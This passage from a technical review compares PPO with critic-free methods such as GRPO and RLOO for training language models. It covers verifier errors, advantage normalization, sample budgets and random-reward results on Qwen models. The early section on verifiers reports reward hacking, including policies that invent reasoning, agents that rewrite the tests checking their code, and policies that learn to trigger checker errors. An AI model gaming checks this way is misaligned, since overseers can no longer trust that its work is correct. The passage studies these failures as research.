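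### Systematic errors in verifiers

Verifiers make repeatable mistakes too. For example, one may accept "1/2" but reject "0.5". Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct, but three use the fraction and five use the decimal. GRPO gives the fractions an advantage of 1.29 and the decimals −0.77. RLOO gives them 0.71 and −0.43, and PPO at λ = 1 gives them 0.63 and −0.38 if its critic predicts the average reward. All three methods train the policy to write fractions. This does little harm if only the format changes, but it spends some of the training on formatting instead of mathematics.

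Accepting wrong work is more dangerous than rejecting correct work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that guess the answer and invent the reasoning, and agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their code. The survey treats these as failures of the evaluator, and both can occur with or without a critic.

Some developers use a trained model as the checker because it can recognize answers written in different ways, but such a model can often be wrong. One of the reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues used as a checker rejected 39 per cent of correct answers, though they did not train PPO with it. A low error rate would not make a checker safe, because a policy can learn to trigger the errors, as it did with the word "python" in Gupta and Joshi's experiment.

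GRPO may learn a rare exploit on hard questions faster than RLOO does. If one response in a group of eight exploits a verifier error and the other seven fail, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. A correct response in an evenly split group gets 1 under GRPO and 0.57 under RLOO. GRPO therefore weights the exploit 2.65 times as heavily as the correct response, while RLOO weights it about 1.75 times as heavily, so the relative weight is about 1.5 times as large under GRPO. Exploits can also raise reward most on hard questions, since a policy that already solves 90 per cent of its problems has little reward left to gain. But the extra weight comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it does not apply to critic-free methods in general.

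The majority-vote experiment by Zhu and colleagues is the closest test of PPO against critic-free methods under a systematically wrong verifier. Its wrong labels were often the starting model's own most common mistakes, so a policy could earn full reward by repeating them. In the results above, neither PPO nor the critic-free methods did consistently better.

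## Other differences between the two groups of studies

Studies using learned reward models mostly trained Pythia, Llama or Gemma models to produce short replies, which another language model judged. Studies using verifiable rewards mostly trained Qwen models, allowed solutions thousands of tokens long and measured accuracy. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking of PPO and critic-free methods, but only if it helped one more than the other.

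Two large studies varied several of these factors, although neither used PPO. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for critic-free training with verifiable rewards. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The table lists their results alongside those of the PPO experiments.

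| Factor | Does an experiment isolate it? | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Partly: Yuan and colleagues ran GRPO and PPO with a repaired critic at two token limits | PPO led on AIME by 6 points at 8,000 tokens and by 10 at 16,000 |
| λ | Yes, within PPO | 12.5 points on AIME between 0.99 and 1, in favour of 0.99; two other studies found 1 best |
| How the critic started | Yes, within PPO | Up to 9.5 points on AIME, depending on the amount of critic pretraining |
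| Samples per prompt | Yes, within critic-free training | Estimated accuracy ceilings of 58.5 to 61 per cent for 8 to 32 samples and a fixed total (Khatri and colleagues) |
| KL penalty | Yes, within PPO | In OpenAI's runs, no change in the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though progress stopped sooner |
| Model family and size | Yes, for PPO and GRPO trained on majority-vote labels | PPO led by 6.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and trailed by 0.6 on Qwen3-8B |
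| Outcome measure | Only between two judges or two ways of marking answers, not between win rate and accuracy | GRPO's lead over PPO on summaries was 11 points with one judge and 17 with another |

The results for λ and critic initialization are directly relevant to ranking PPO against critic-free methods, which have neither setting. Both effects are larger than most published gaps between PPO and GRPO. The KL result is less informative because it comes only from PPO, and GRPO applies the KL penalty differently.

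### Rankings at different model sizes

Li trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The eight methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, DPO and three relatives of it (IPO, KTO and SimPO), and three variants of GRPO. The software also supports PPO, but Li did not train a model with it. These are the accuracies of the main methods, in per cent:

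| Method | 1.5B, strict marking | 7B, strict marking | 7B, flexible marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO (a GRPO variant) | 58.0 | – | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict marking, which requires the expected answer format, SimPO rose from last place at the smaller model size to first at 7 billion parameters, while SFT fell from second place to last. Under flexible marking, which accepts the right number anywhere in the response, SimPO came fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters, so much of its rise under strict marking was due to better formatting. SFT's fall is more robust, since it also dropped from first place to last under flexible marking.

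The GRPO variants ran only at the two smallest sizes, so the ranking inversion between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters concerns methods that learn from fixed data. SGRPO moved from fifth of eight at 0.5 billion parameters to first at 1.5 billion. This gives reason to doubt that a ranking from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model holds for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it doesn't show that the order of PPO and GRPO changes with model size.

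Li's statistical tests do not cover the inversion either. They compare 19 variants of DPO with DPO itself at 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds each and Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two groups have equal variance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, to limit false positives across the 19 comparisons. At that threshold, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.

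At 7 billion parameters there was effectively one run per method, because a software fault kept the random seeds from changing the order of the data and repeated runs were identical. Li fixed the fault and repeated runs only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so Li attributes the inversion to scale. But the 3-billion-parameter comparison is a weak test of LoRA's effect on mathematical ability, because strict marking rejected most answers at that size. The untrained model scored 10.7 per cent under strict marking and 62.9 per cent under flexible marking.

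### Removing the division by the standard deviation

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy on held-out problems to estimate the ceiling that accuracy would approach with more compute. Results were similar whether they divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. They chose the batch version for their final method, ScaleRL. When they switched ScaleRL back to GRPO's group division in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling changed by no more than their error margin of 2 percentage points.

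*Magistral* (2025) also reports no significant difference between the three versions in test performance or in how fast response length grew. *Part I* (2025), however, found that removing the division made training Qwen3 models more stable on easy problems, where nearly all responses soon earned the same reward, but made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied.

The division matters more with graded rewards because it can magnify small differences between them. In an experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), removing the division led to faster learning and a higher peak reward. But the version without division also multiplied every advantage by 6, so part of the gain may have come from larger updates. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, dropped the division for a similar reason but does not report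 a comparison.

A penalty on length can cause the same problem even when a program checks the answers. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) considers a prompt for which every response is correct and the penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest response gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

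The penalty's strength, α, cancels out, as the bonus's coefficient did in Wang's household tasks. In the experiment, the division quickly reduced both response length and accuracy.

These results show an interaction between the reward and the algorithm, but that interaction doesn't explain the disagreement over PPO. If the division hurts GRPO mainly under graded rewards, GRPO should do worse against PPO under learned rewards than under answer checks, but the published results are closer to the opposite.

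Other implementation details had larger effects. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The same change made little difference in the finished ScaleRL method at 8 billion parameters, so its value depended on the other settings. They also found that runs with small batches could lead early and fall behind later, so a comparison stopped after a few hundred steps may favour the wrong method.

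Studies can also differ in how they implement methods of the same name. Khatri and colleagues chose a loss called CISPO for ScaleRL, while a method of that name reached only 5.2 per cent on GSM8K in Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Li limited each token's probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas Khatri and colleagues tried upper limits of 4, 5 and 8 and saw no significant difference among them.

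### Counting samples

Critic-free methods usually need several responses per prompt, while PPO can work with one. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, gives the example of Olmo 3, an open model whose training used batches of 512 responses, eight for each of 64 prompts. PPO could spend the same 512 responses on 512 different prompts. A smaller budget makes the options easier to compare:

| Method | Prompts | Responses generated | Responses in the policy update | Critic to train |
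|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one response each | 64 | 64 | 64 | yes |
| RLOO, four each, same number of responses | 16 | 64 | 64 | no |
| RLOO, four each, same prompts | 64 | 256 | 256 | no |
| ReMax, one sampled and one greedy each | 32 | 64 | 32 | no |

The critic requires memory and computing but no extra samples, because it learns from responses the policy has already generated. Wolfe notes that the critic can be a separate copy of the model or, to use less memory and computing, an extra output layer that shares the policy's weights. RLOO has four times as much text to learn from as PPO when both methods use the same number of prompts. Matching the number of responses instead gives PPO four times as many prompts and leaves the critic's memory and computing out of the comparison.

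The better use of 64 responses depends on where the noise comes from. Let B be the variance of the average gradient from one prompt to another, and W the variance of single responses around their prompt's average. With P prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the batch gradient is roughly

$$\frac{B}{P} + \frac{W}{PK}$$

Suppose W is 20 times B when the baseline is perfect. PPO at λ = 1 with a perfect critic then has a variance of 21B/64. RLOO with 16 prompts has four times as much variance between prompts, and its baseline, the average of only three rewards, raises W by about a third. Its total is about 30.7B/64, so it needs about 94 responses to match PPO's 64. But if RLOO trains at least 1.5 times as fast because it has no critic, it can generate 94 responses in the time PPO takes to generate 64. Hugging Face measured a speedup of two to three times on summaries. PPO's critic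 is also never perfect, which further reduces PPO's advantage over RLOO.

Khatri and colleagues divided a fixed batch of 768 responses into groups of 8, 16, 24 or 32. The estimated ceilings were 58.5, 61, 59 and 59.5 per cent respectively, and they describe the curves as essentially unchanged. Variance between prompts was probably a small part of the noise in these runs. The experiment did not test one response per prompt with a critic, so it can't show whether PPO would have used the same batch better.

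In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt for RLOO and one for PPO, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled the same number per question for every method. Only the first comparison therefore gave critic-free training the advantage of extra responses. That advantage can't account for all of PPO's deficit in *Back to Basics*, because REINFORCE with a single response per prompt also beat PPO.

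### Qwen models and random rewards

Most of the answer-check comparisons used Qwen models, and some of these models improve on mathematics tests even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

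Random rewards give every response an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the average update is also zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which can favour tokens that are already likely. With ε at 0.2, clipping would stop an increase for a token with a probability of 0.85 only above 1.02, which a probability cannot reach. It can still stop a decrease once the probability falls below 0.68, so the token's probability tends to rise. In Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, the share of responses that reasoned in computer code without running it rose from 65 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

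Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame memorized test questions instead. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of them exactly, against 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it completed none exactly. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Exact answers were so rare that the correct reward gave partial credit for close ones, while the random reward was still 0 or 1, so the two rewards differed in more than accuracy.

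They also found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with a chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, than without one. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' reported accuracies with official or standardized results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

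#### Later replies

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in its Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, and the model often improved with clipping turned off. Random rewards also improved QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way, so contamination alone does not guarantee improvement. But the Llama result can't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues describe both that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

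Their own explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less. If n of a group's G responses are correct, random rewards remove an average of n(G − n)/G from the total advantage that correct responses should receive. With 16 responses, that is 4 when 8 are correct and 0.94 when 15 are. But accurate rewards would have provided exactly this total, so the average signal left is zero for every model. The calculation can explain why training a strong model is steadier, but not why the model improves.

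*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on only a few questions, and these were the same whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This fits a change in formatting better than new mathematical ability.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that memorization can't fully explain, because the problems were newly generated. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which used more selective data. When the later version had written the training responses, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs and the earlier version gained 2.9. Both versions trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, so the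 difference must come from the models themselves. Individual runs varied widely. With responses from the earlier version, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, although its best run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Rankings measured on Qwen are questionable whichever explanation is right. In the original experiment, correct rewards improved scores by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. If one algorithm beats another by 2 points on such a model, it may have used the reward better or only strengthened the model's existing behaviors faster. Running each algorithm with random rewards as a control would help distinguish these possibilities. The random-reward experiments described here used GRPO or close variants of it, so they don't show whether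 PPO would gain as much from random rewards.

The model family also affects how much harm a bad reward does. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy can't exploit an error it never triggers, and that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking in an experiment where Qwen models of similar size did not. The ranking of two algorithms under a flawed verifier could therefore change with the model.

### Whether tuning and length are enough

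PPO's results vary so much within each kind of reward that the difference in reward may not be needed to explain why the two groups of studies disagree. Two teams used PPO with learned rewards to train Pythia models of the same size to summarize Reddit posts, and their win rates differed by 10 points. That gap is about as large as RLOO's lead over PPO in *Back to Basics*, where one PPO policy wrote replies averaging only 16.5 tokens. On contest mathematics, Yuan and colleagues moved PPO from 30 points below GRPO to 6 points above it by repairing the critic while keeping the same answer check.

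Response length can explain why these settings matter more in some studies than in others. With λ below 1, a poor critic does more lasting damage on long solutions than on short summaries, because almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens of a long solution. A good critic also helps more on long solutions, because there are more steps to distinguish. On this account, critic-free methods do well on short replies because a critic adds little there, and PPO outperforms them on long solutions only when developers put effort into its critic. Google's benchmark fits this account, since its summaries stayed short and PPO was not among the methods it listed as strong under the computed reward. However, its hyperparameter sweep did not include λ.

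But some of the cases where PPO did worse are hard to explain by poor tuning or length. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, PPO did worse than REINFORCE at 70 billion parameters even though its critic was initialized from the reward model. The reward can also change the gap between methods. When Fu and colleagues limited the effect of extreme scores, PPO benefited more than GRPO.

Tuning and response length also depend partly on the reward. The kind of reward affects how developers can initialize PPO's critic, and a reward model that scores long replies higher will lengthen them during training. An experiment that matched critics and response lengths would therefore remove some of the reward's own effect along with the confounding.

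Tuning has more evidence behind it than the reward as an explanation for the size of the gaps, because changes to PPO alone have moved its scores by 10 to 36 points. The evidence for the reward is narrower because Fu and colleagues changed the shape of a learned reward and did not replace it with an answer check. Their result shows that the reward can affect the ranking, but it does not show that the reward caused the split between the two groups of studies.
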